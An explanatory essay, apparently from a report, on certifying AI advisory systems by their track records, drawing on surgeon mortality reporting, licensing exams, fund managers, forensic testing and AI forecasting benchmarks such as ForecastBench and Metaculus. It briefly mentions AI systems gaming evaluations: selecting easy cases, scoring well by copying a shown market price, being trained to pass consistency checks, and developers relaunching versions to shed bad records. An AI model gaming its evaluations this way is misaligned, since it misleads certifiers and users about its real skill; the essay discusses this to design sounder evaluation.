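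Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some care-givers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose care-givers lack access. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other things may have changed at the same time. A cheaper option is to record the model's forecasts without showing them to doctors. This prevents the forecasts from influencing the outcomes, but it can't show what doctors would do with the advice.

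An outcome may be useless for scoring advice even if the advice didn't change it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a forecast can change how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome itself. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, her death can't show whether the forecast was right, even if she would have died anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. But doctors may have kept treating those patients because they seemed stronger, and their survival would then make the forecasts look too pessimistic.

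### Outcomes nobody sees

Sometimes the advice determines whether there is any outcome to score. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve.

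Suppose an AI adviser recommends approving 600 of 1,000 loan applications, the bank follows every recommendation, and 570 of the borrowers repay. The adviser was right about 95% of the applications it recommended, but its accuracy across all 1,000 depends on how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. It is 57% if all of them would have and 97% if none would have. More careful record-keeping can't narrow that range, because the bank never observes whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

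The bank could narrow this range by lending to a random 40 of the 400 rejected applicants. If 30 repay, then about three-quarters of the rejections were mistakes, and the adviser was right about 67% of the time, give or take five points. The bank would lose money on the other ten loans. Randomly overriding the adviser is much harder to justify when it has warned that a drug may kill the patient.

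Lakkaraju's group proposed a method that uses differences in leniency between human decision-makers. Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 90% while a strict one approves 70%. The certifier takes the lenient officer's approved loans and removes those the AI system considers riskiest, until the remaining loans equal 70% of that officer's applications. The certifier then compares the default rate among these loans with the rate among the strict officer's. The method provides no information about applicants whom even the lenient officer refuses.

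Missing outcomes can also hide changes in the world. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. The model might place stem-cell transplant recipients in this group. Their survival rate could then fall because they no longer get ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out.

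People sometimes ignore an advisory system's advice, and these cases provide a few of the outcomes that are missing when people follow it. A certificate could make such cases rarer. If doctors trusted a certified system and stopped overriding it, the certifier would have less evidence for deciding whether to renew the certificate. The certifier could require the provider to keep a small random comparison group wherever this is safe.

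### Substitutes for missing outcomes

**Agreement rates** can reveal departures from ordinary practice, but they can also fall because a system is better than its reviewers. Suppose physicians answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. A system that copies them perfectly agrees with them 100% of the time and is right 90% of the time. A system that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, agrees with them on only 86% of questions (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10).

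Reviewers should also answer before they see the system's recommendation. Kahneman and Klein describe how people asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 then give much higher estimates than people asked the same question about $30,000. A physician who sees the system's answer first may be drawn towards it in the same way.

**Consistency checks** need neither outcomes nor reviewers. If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance in an election that only one can win, at least one forecast must be wrong. Someone could sell the forecaster a bet on each candidate for 60 cents, pay a dollar on the winning bet, and keep 20 cents whoever won. If one of the two is certain to win, forecasting 50% for each would earn a better Brier score than the inconsistent pair (0.25 rather than 0.26), whoever won.

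*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten such checks and measures each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. One check uses conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a bill passes, and a 40% chance that the courts would strike it down if it passed, it should give a 20% chance that the bill passes and is struck down.

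They tested versions of eight language models on questions from prediction markets and on others generated from news articles. Across the models, consistency on the conditional check correlated strongly with better Brier scores, at 0.92 for the market questions and 0.71 for the news questions. Other checks were less useful. The simplest, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

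Part of the correlation may exist only because more capable models are better at both consistency and forecasting. When Paleka and colleagues forced a model to be more consistent, its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster can also pass several checks by answering 50% to every question. Consistency checks can be used today to find contradictions in forecasts about 2050, but they can't detect false beliefs that are consistent with each other. They also become less informative once developers train systems to pass them.

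**Scoring by predicted peer judgement** rewards an adviser for predicting what other informed people will say. In the simplest version, the adviser's score depends on how close its prediction is to a panel's average answer. If the panel is knowledgeable and answers honestly, this can expose an adviser that knows nothing about the subject. But an adviser that notices an error everyone else makes has to repeat it to score well.

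The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a cleverer version in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it, and answers score well if they are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of specialists say that a drug is unsafe for patients with kidney disease, but they had predicted that only 20% would. "Unsafe" scores ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69, and "safe" scores ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29, even though most specialists gave that answer. The idea is that people who know about the danger also know that many colleagues don't, while the others expect almost everyone to agree with them.

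This can find knowledge held by a minority, but not an error the whole panel shares. It also relies on people answering honestly and independently. A panel of AI systems trained on similar text could share many errors, and a language model might be good at predicting what specialists will say without being able to tell whether they are right.

A certifier can test any of these substitutes on questions whose outcomes it knows, as Paleka and colleagues did, but the earlier caution about questions without an answer key also applies.

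### Five advisory tasks compared

The cue ratings in this table follow Kahneman and Klein's discussion of each kind of field. The other ratings are rough judgements about typical practice. An adviser could have acquired skill in a field with strong cues, and the remaining columns concern whether the adviser's record would show that skill.

| Advisory task | Regular cues? | Prompt? | Frequent? | Unambiguous? | Independent of the advice? | Seen when people reject the advice? |
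|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommending shares for a month | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, unless many investors follow it | Yes, because prices are public |
| Recommending loans | Weak | Partly, since defaults can take years | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since interest rates affect defaults | Only if the bank lends anyway |
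| Recommending prescription renewals | Fairly strong | For some harms, but not for others | Yes | Partly, since symptoms can have other causes | No, since the advice affects treatment | Partly, since nobody sees the result of the other choice |
| Advising on long-range policy | Almost none | No | No | No | No | Rarely, since governments can't try both policies |

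## What the records of human professionals show

Most patients can't check their doctor's advice, and governments have licensed doctors for more than a century. But a medical licence depends very little on how the doctor's patients fared. Researchers who have tried to judge professionals by their results have found out why, and where results can help.

### How a doctor earns a licence

To get a full licence in the United States, a doctor must finish medical school, pass a three-step national examination and treat patients under supervision for one to three years, depending on the state. Specialists train for longer and usually sit a further examination, set by a body such as the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). Proposals to license medical AI borrow parts of this process.

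A full medical licence legally allows a doctor to practise nearly all of medicine. Hospitals set narrower limits by granting each doctor "privileges" for particular procedures. Doctors renew their licences every few years, mostly by paying a fee and taking courses. The state board can suspend or revoke a licence after a complaint, a criminal conviction or a malpractice case.

Patients' outcomes enter this system mainly through complaints. A board may hear about a patient whom the doctor harmed, but it rarely learns how many similar patients she treated well, so it can't calculate an error rate. Some hospitals do check complication rates before renewing a doctor's privileges. Supervisors also see how some of a trainee's patients turn out, but their ratings reflect whether senior doctors approve of her work, which makes them closer to an agreement rate. Finance is no stricter, since an American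 can qualify as an investment adviser by passing an examination, without showing that any past advice made money.

### Surgeons operate too rarely

Death rates for individual surgeons often rest on too few operations to identify poor performers, even though a death is unambiguous and usually comes soon after the operation if the operation caused it. The National Health Service in England began publishing these rates in June 2013. *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2013) describes a study by Kate Walker and colleagues of whether surgeons operate often enough for the rates to be informative. A heart surgeon does around 100 operations a year, but a bowel cancer surgeon does only about 10. The typical bowel cancer surgeon would need to do ten times as many for the rates to identify even six in ten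 of the truly poor performers. When the researchers pooled three years of results, about three-quarters of surgeons had done enough heart or hip-fracture operations, compared with 17% for bowel cancer and 9% for operations to remove the gullet or stomach.

*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) reports similar calculations for six procedures in the UK. The median colon cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years, and about 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. With 55 operations, a standard statistical limit would flag only about 20 of every 100 surgeons whose true death rate was 9%. Thyroid surgery is so safe that a surgeon with five times the usual death rate could probably finish a whole career without the figures showing it. The published data rated all but one of the 3,278 surgeons across the six procedures acceptable, but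 because the figures can miss such high death rates, that rating is weak evidence that a surgeon is safe.

A certifier could lower its threshold for flagging surgeons, but it would then wrongly flag more good ones. Suppose it flags anyone with five or more deaths in 55 operations. This catches 56% of surgeons with a true death rate of 9%, but also flags 2.4% of those with a true rate of 3%. If 20 surgeons in 1,000 have the higher rate and the rest have the lower one, the certifier flags 11 of the 20 and 24 of the other 980, so about two-thirds of the surgeons it flags have the lower rate.

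A patient's survival also depends on anaesthetists, nurses and intensive care, so a death rate may not measure the surgeon well. Harrison and colleagues note a controversy, at least in heart surgery, about how much the operating surgeon can change a patient's risk of dying. Both groups of researchers recommend reporting rare outcomes by hospital and using more common outcomes for individual surgeons.

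### New York's heart surgery results

New York has published hospitals' death rates for bypass surgery since 1990. Its method is more careful than a raw count. New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) explains that hospitals report about 40 risk factors for every patient. From these, the department estimates each patient's chance of dying and averages the estimates to get an expected death rate for the hospital. It then divides the actual rate by the expected rate and multiplies by the state average, which was 1.56% for bypass surgery in 2015. Here are five of the 38 hospitals:

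| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Expected rate | Risk-adjusted rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 2.06% | 12.60% | 4.60–27.43% |
| University Hospital, Upstate | 31 | 1 | 1.06% | 4.75% | 0.06–26.44% |
| NYP-Queens | 117 | 0 | 0.83% | 0.00% | 0.00–5.88% |
| St. Peter's | 344 | 1 | 1.05% | 0.43% | 0.01–2.39% |
| St. Francis | 481 | 9 | 1.88% | 1.54% | 0.70–2.93% |

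Only the Brooklyn hospital differed significantly from the state average. St. Peter's had a risk-adjusted rate barely a quarter of the average, but even 344 operations weren't enough to rule out luck. The clean record at NYP-Queens was compatible with a true rate nearly four times the average.

Readmissions were more informative because they were more common. About 13% of bypass patients returned to hospital within 30 days, and on this measure the same report identified three hospitals as significantly worse than average and four as significantly better. The department cautions that a readmission doesn't always reflect poor care. A certifier often faces this trade-off, because common outcomes show differences sooner but tend to be less serious and harder to interpret.

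The report came out in February 2018 and covered operations up to November 2015. A surgeon may not have changed much in the meantime, but an AI developer could have replaced its system several times.

Records like these can still justify taking action against the worst performers. In Massachusetts, according to *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, annual reports identified two hospitals with significantly high death rates after heart surgery. One had high rates for several years in a row, and its programme was temporarily suspended. Patients' opinions would have been a poor substitute for these reports. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* found almost no correlation (−0.06) between online ratings and risk-adjusted death rates among 614 heart surgeons in five states. Nearly all the surgeons had ratings, with an average of 4.4 out of 5, but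 the median surgeon had only four reviews.

### Published results can change who gets surgery

Surgeons know how the public will judge them and have some choice over whom they operate on. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are fairly healthy, and 1% of them would die after an operation. The other 20 are very sick, and 10% of them would die with an operation and 20% without one. A surgeon who operates on everyone has a death rate of 2.8%. If she turns the sick patients away, her death rate falls to 1%, but the expected number of deaths among the 100 patients rises from 2.8 to 4.8.

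Risk adjustment should remove the temptation to avoid sick patients, but it can only use what hospitals record. A surgeon who meets the patient may notice frailty that isn't on the form. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) adds that a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, so a cautious surgeon may avoid sick patients even if the adjustment is right on average.

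To see whether this happened, they compared New York and Pennsylvania, which both introduced mandatory reports on bypass surgery in the early 1990s, with the other states. They used data on elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. Their comparison group was people admitted with heart attacks, whom surgeons couldn't select because such patients generally go to hospital whatever the surgeons there would prefer. If the reports had no effect on selection, bypass patients and heart attack patients should have followed similar trends.

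In the two reporting states, the average bypass patient became 4% to 5% less ill relative to those in other states, measured by how much hospital care patients had needed in the previous year, while the average heart attack patient did not become less ill. Surgeons did more bypass operations on heart attack patients, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones. Among patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a significant increase among these sicker patients in only one of two versions of the analysis.

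The reports also did some good. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their conclusion assumes that nothing else changed heart care in those two states at the same time.

Other evidence is mixed. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to do a bypass on a high-risk patient than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which the state didn't publish results. Several earlier studies of New York found large improvements in care, but Dranove and colleagues point out that these looked only at patients who had the operation, a group that changes when surgeons select their patients. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes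 on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues) covers 111,431 bowel cancer patients in England, diagnosed before and after reporting of individual surgeons' results began. The study found no sign that surgeons had started avoiding risky patients, and deaths after planned surgery fell. *Mechanisms and effects of public reporting of surgeon outcomes* (Behrendt and Groene), a literature review, found some studies that suggest harmful selection, but too little evidence to conclude that reporting surgeons' results improves quality.

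New York's own remedy, introduced in 2006, was to stop counting patients who were in cardiogenic shock (very low blood pressure with an extremely high risk of death) before surgery, so that surgeons could accept them without worrying about their records. This removed 610 operations, or 1% of the total, from the 2013–2015 report. The exclusion protects these patients, but the published record no longer covers some of the hardest cases.

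An AI system can also avoid hard cases by declining to answer or passing them to a human, which may be the right thing to do. But the certifier should follow every patient who comes to the system, including the ones it passes on, just as Dranove and colleagues followed everyone with a heart attack.

### Examinations that predict outcomes

If individual records are so weak, it matters whether doctors' examinations are any better. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, linked new hospital doctors' scores on ABIM's certification examination, and their supervisors' ratings at the end of training, to their patients' outcomes. The study covered about half a million hospital stays and nearly 7,000 doctors over three years, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated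 with Fewer Deaths* (2024).

Patients whose doctors had examination scores in the top quarter were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter, and about 9% less likely to be readmitted within a week of discharge. Supervisors' ratings didn't predict either outcome, even though the supervisors had watched these doctors work for years, possibly because supervisors are reluctant to give low marks to people they work with. This is a reason to be wary of relying on experts' approval of a trainee or an AI system.

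ABIM sets the examination and employs several of the researchers, so it has an interest in the result. The scores were also not randomly assigned, so something else about high scorers may explain part of the difference.

The effect is far too small to see in one doctor's record. About 3.5% of patients died within a week, so an 8% reduction is roughly three deaths per 1,000 admissions. By the formula for comparing two advisers, reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 68,000 patients per doctor. The doctors in the study averaged about 66 patients each. The evidence for the examination therefore came from pooling many doctors' records, and the examination can then help certify a doctor who has hardly any record of her own.

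### Fund managers: skill exists, but whose?

Fund managers have long, public numerical records. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used them to ask how much of the variation between funds was luck. They studied 3,156 American funds from 1984 to 2006 and estimated each fund's "alpha", the return it earned beyond a passive portfolio of similar shares.

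They then simulated a world in which every fund's true alpha was zero. To do this, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, drew 273 months at random and recalculated every alpha. They repeated this 10,000 times. If the real funds' alphas were more spread out than the simulated ones, luck alone could not explain the spread.

Because some estimates were more precise than others, Fama and French ranked funds by alpha divided by its standard error. After costs, the fund that ranked above 95% of the others scored 1.54, while luck alone would have given 1.68. The fund that ranked above only 10% scored −2.34, against −1.32 from luck. This means few managers earned enough to cover their costs, and many fell well short. When the researchers added back the funds' expenses, the score at the 95% mark rose to 2.04, which suggests that some managers had skill. Their best estimate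 was that true alphas before expenses had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, so fewer than one fund in six beat its benchmark by more than that.

Later researchers have questioned how precise these conclusions are. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied two versions of the test to British funds. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck in one version, and all of them failed in the version Fama and French use. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu re-examined both versions in a paper also called *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. They found that the Fama–French version can miss skilled funds, while the other too readily classifies funds as skilled.

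Even if the test were perfect, it would show how much skill there is among funds in general, but not which managers have it. In notes on the study, Cochrane explains that the effect of luck on an average return shrinks only with the square root of time. Suppose a manager's skill lets her beat the benchmark by 1.25% a year, and luck moves the fund's return by about 5 percentage points either way in a typical year. It would take 64 years for her average margin over the benchmark to be two standard errors above zero. The funds in the study had an average history of 112 months, or just over nine years. An AI system that picks shares with the same modest skill would also need a 64-year record.

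### Forensic examiners and tests with known answers

Fingerprint examiners rarely find out for certain whether they were right in a real case. A court might convict because of an examiner's evidence, so a conviction can't confirm that evidence. Researchers therefore test examiners' accuracy on prints whose source the researchers already know.

Bradford Ulery and colleagues published the best-known study of fingerprint examiners' accuracy in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. When the prints came from different people, examiners wrongly declared a match 0.1% of the time. When they came from the same person, examiners wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. R. Austin Hicklin and colleagues reported similar rates in 2025, with 0.2% false matches and 4.2% false exclusions.

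These figures describe the profession better than they describe any one examiner. In the 2011 study, each examiner judged an average of about 24 usable pairs from different people. By the rule of three, an examiner who made no false matches could still have an underlying false-match rate as high as 12%.

A study of firearms examiners shows why the scoring rule has to cover unanswered questions. In 2014 David Baldwin and colleagues at Ames Laboratory asked 218 examiners to compare cartridge cases. In 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns, examiners made 22 false matches and called 735 inconclusive. The error rate is 1.0% if the certifier counts every comparison, 1.5% if it leaves out the inconclusive ones, and 35% if it counts them as errors. Each rule is defensible, so the certifier has to choose one before it sees the results. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the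 average rate overstated how often most examiners erred and greatly understated it for a few.

Laboratories also give their staff routine proficiency tests, which may be easier than real work. According to a 2016 report by President Obama's science advisers, the head of a large test supplier said publicly that the forensic community favours easy tests. Examiners also usually know when they are being tested, so the Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work.

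### Weighting experts by their answers

Engineers and officials sometimes need numbers that nobody can yet measure, such as the chance that an ageing dam will fail. Roger Cooke developed a method for combining experts' estimates in such cases. It scores experts against known results, as tournaments for political forecasters do, but then uses the scores to decide how much weight to give each expert's estimate of the unknown number.

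Each expert first answers about ten questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know. For each one, she gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If her ranges are right, then over ten questions the truth should fall outside them about once. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. The method multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Here are two invented experts, with information scores of 1 and 2:

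| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score | Calibration × information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in ten questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Cautious expert | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 95% |
| Overconfident expert | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 5% |

The overconfident expert's ranges are more informative, but half the true answers fall outside them, so she gets hardly any weight. An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

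Weighting experts by performance is useful only if their scores on the known questions carry over to others. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies by cross-validation. They set the weights using 80% of the known questions in each study, checked the weighted forecasts on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every such split. On calibration and information combined, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, a result this strong would occur by chance about once in 1,500 tries. The advantage came from narrower ranges. The equally weighted forecasts were somewhat better calibrated but about half as informative.

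So even ten or so questions can help decide how much weight to give each expert. This is much easier than certification, because the panel has to give an answer anyway and only needs to do better than it would by weighting everyone equally. Cooke is also testing his own method here. And the experts could do worse on the questions that matter most, because those are harder or further in the future.

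### Why a thin record can be enough for a person

A newly qualified doctor has hardly any scored outcomes, but relying on her can still be reasonable, partly because thousands of doctors before her took similar courses and examinations. Evidence about them, like the ABIM study, is also evidence about her. There are far fewer AI systems to learn from, and developers may build the next one quite differently. A study that found a link between examination scores and outcomes for current systems might then be only weak evidence about the new one.

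People's **abilities are also correlated**. A doctor who can answer hard questions about kidney disease will almost certainly notice that a recorded weight of 700 kilograms is a typing error. Examiners don't test for this because practically everyone who passes could do it. An AI system might answer the hard questions and still accept the 700 kilograms. So a certifier can't leave out the easy questions or assume that an examination designed for people covers everything an AI system could get wrong.

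A doctor's skill usually changes gradually, and her record stays with her when she changes jobs. An AI system, however, can be replaced overnight. Its developer could also retire a version with a bad record and offer a new one with no record, so a certifier should keep records by developer as well as by version.

Finally, a doctor has **personal liability**. She can lose her licence, income and reputation, which gives her a reason to take care even in cases nobody will score, and to refuse work she can't do. An AI system has no livelihood to lose. Courts and regulators can penalise the company behind it, which should encourage the company to test its product and watch for errors. But the company isn't present for each decision, and it may find it cheaper to pay for occasional harm than to prevent it.

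### What a certifier can do with an AI system

AI systems are much easier to test, which makes up for some of this. The fingerprint researchers could ask each volunteer for only about 100 comparisons. They could give an AI system all 744 pairs in an afternoon, then rotate the images and see whether its answers changed. A doctor might see a particular dangerous drug interaction twice in her career, but a certifier could write 3,000 cases with that interaction and test the system on all of them. If the system made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate for such cases would be 0.1%. The certifier can also give rival systems identical patients, so none can look good by avoiding the sicker ones.

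Copies of one version of an AI system can also share a record. If 1,000 clinics each use the same version for 55 patients, the certifier can judge it on 55,000 cases, whereas 1,000 surgeons with 55 operations each must be judged separately on 55. The true gain may be smaller, because cases within a clinic may not be independent. The copies also share every flaw, so a poor version could make the same mistake in all 1,000 clinics before anyone has enough outcomes to notice, while a poor surgeon harms only her own patients.

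The 3,000 written cases are still an examination, and real patients may differ from them. To check whether the results hold in practice, a certifier could mix some of those cases into the system's ordinary work, as the Houston laboratory does with its examiners. It could then compare the system's error rate on those cases with its error rate on a random sample of real patients whose outcomes the certifier has followed.

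## Scored forecasts: AI systems judged against real events

Forecasts of public events, such as elections, provide some of the clearest track records, because everyone can see the outcome whether or not anyone followed the forecast. Psychologists have also scored human forecasters for about forty years, so a certifier can compare AI systems' scores with theirs.

### How well people forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts between the mid-1980s and 2003, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave more than 80,000 probabilities, typically by dividing 100% among three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying the same. On average they were barely more accurate than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and less accurate than simple formulas that extended recent trends.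 Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts with more media attention did somewhat worse than the rest.

IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. The organisers chose questions where a sensible forecast would lie between 10% and 90%, so nobody could build a good record by forecasting near-certainties.

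After the first year, the project picked out the best 2% of its volunteers and called them superforecasters. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the superforecasters' Brier scores averaged 0.25 and the other volunteers' scores averaged 0.37. The project used an older scale that runs from 0 to 2, so these scores equal about 0.125 and 0.185 on the usual scale.

The superforecasters pulled further ahead in the second year, whereas they would have fallen back to the average if their scores had been pure luck. Across the tournament, the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, so someone two standard deviations better than average one year would be about 1.3 better the next. But some of the superforecasters' second-year gain may have come from working in teams, which the project had also put them into. Its randomised comparisons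 showed that teams forecast better than individuals.

Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, explains that it uses only questions that are still open when the forecasts come in, so no model can have read the answers. Each round has 500 questions. Half, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the other half from databases of information such as share prices and economic statistics.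 The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) explains that a new entrant waits 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard because the institute found that it needs about that long to estimate performance reliably.

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the scoring has to allow for difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) worked out from the published code how the scoring does this for market questions. For each question, the scorer takes the forecast's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and a price of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.05.

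The scorer averages these differences and adds back the market's average error over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. It then converts the total into an index, (1 − √total) × 100, on which perfect forecasts would score 100. The superforecasters' average difference was −0.0173, so their total was 0.0596 and their index 75.6.

Superforecasters led clearly in the 2024 paper. In October 2025 they still had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system came from a company called Cassi AI, and it also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus's figures for those questions in August add some useful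 points of comparison:

| Forecaster, market questions only | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the market price shown with the question | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The one-point lead could easily be due to chance. On the adjusted scale, Cassi's system beat the superforecasters by 0.0047, while the 95% confidence interval around each score was about 0.034 wide. The institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for the overall comparison, meaning that a gap at least this favourable to one side would be common if the two were equally accurate. They may be equally accurate, or either may be modestly better.

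The superforecaster data are also old and limited. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the two groups never forecast the same ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

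The third row of the table matters most to a certifier. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for each market question, so a system with no judgement can score 70.9 by repeating it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entrants scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of entrants, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Without the price, the baseline models scored about as well as someone who answers 50% every time.

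A certificate should give the adviser's margin over the information it received, as well as its score. An adviser that repeats good public information, such as a market price, can help an official who hasn't seen it, but she could look it up herself, and the adviser would have nothing to repeat on questions that no market covers. The margin is also more stable than the score. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell 4.7 points although none of their forecasts had changed, because the later questions were harder and raised the average error that the scorer adds back.

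### Teams of bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions during the same period. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to April 2026. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their past records. They answered 99 scored questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. On most of these questions, Metaculus used the median forecast of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on 198 other questions, so luck in the selection couldn't inflate the bots' score.

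On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 66%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.66) = −9.5. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
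|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (Q3) | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Autumn 2024 (Q4) | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Mid-2025 (Q2) | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of −20 means the probability the bots typically gave to what happened was about 18% lower than the professionals', and −0.26 means it was about 0.3% lower. The bots closed nearly the whole gap in a year. The confidence interval for spring 2026 was also less than half as wide as the one for mid-2025, with about the same number of questions, which suggests that the bots' probabilities had become more like the professionals'.

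However, a user would probably consult one bot instead of the median of ten. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professional team. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that season, and four did by summer. Metaculus warns that luck affects these individual rankings more than the team comparison. Bot makers could also change their systems during the season, so a season's score may cover several versions and not accurately describe any one of them.

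### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, Hindustan Times reports. The questions spanned about four months and covered the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The newspaper does not give the winning margin.

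The Cup has about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus's spring tournament for bots gives a rough idea of how much luck can affect scores over so few questions. Its top ten bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 on nearly 300 questions, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. With fifty questions, the intervals would be about 21 points wide, nearly four times the gap between first and tenth. The Cup uses a somewhat different scoring rule, but a single season is still very unlikely to identify the best forecaster.

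The Cup also rewards persistence, because entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the answer. This favours those who answer every question and update often. In the spring 2026 Cup, only about 54 of more than 1,100 participants answered over three-quarters of the questions. A bot can keep forecasting without losing interest or taking breaks. An official might value that in an adviser, but it isn't the same as better judgement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such placings as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

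The placing of three AI systems in the top five is stronger evidence than the win itself, because it is less likely that all three were lucky. Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems. Together with the results against professionals, these results make it reasonable to believe that the best AI systems now forecast short-range public events about as well as very good human forecasters do.

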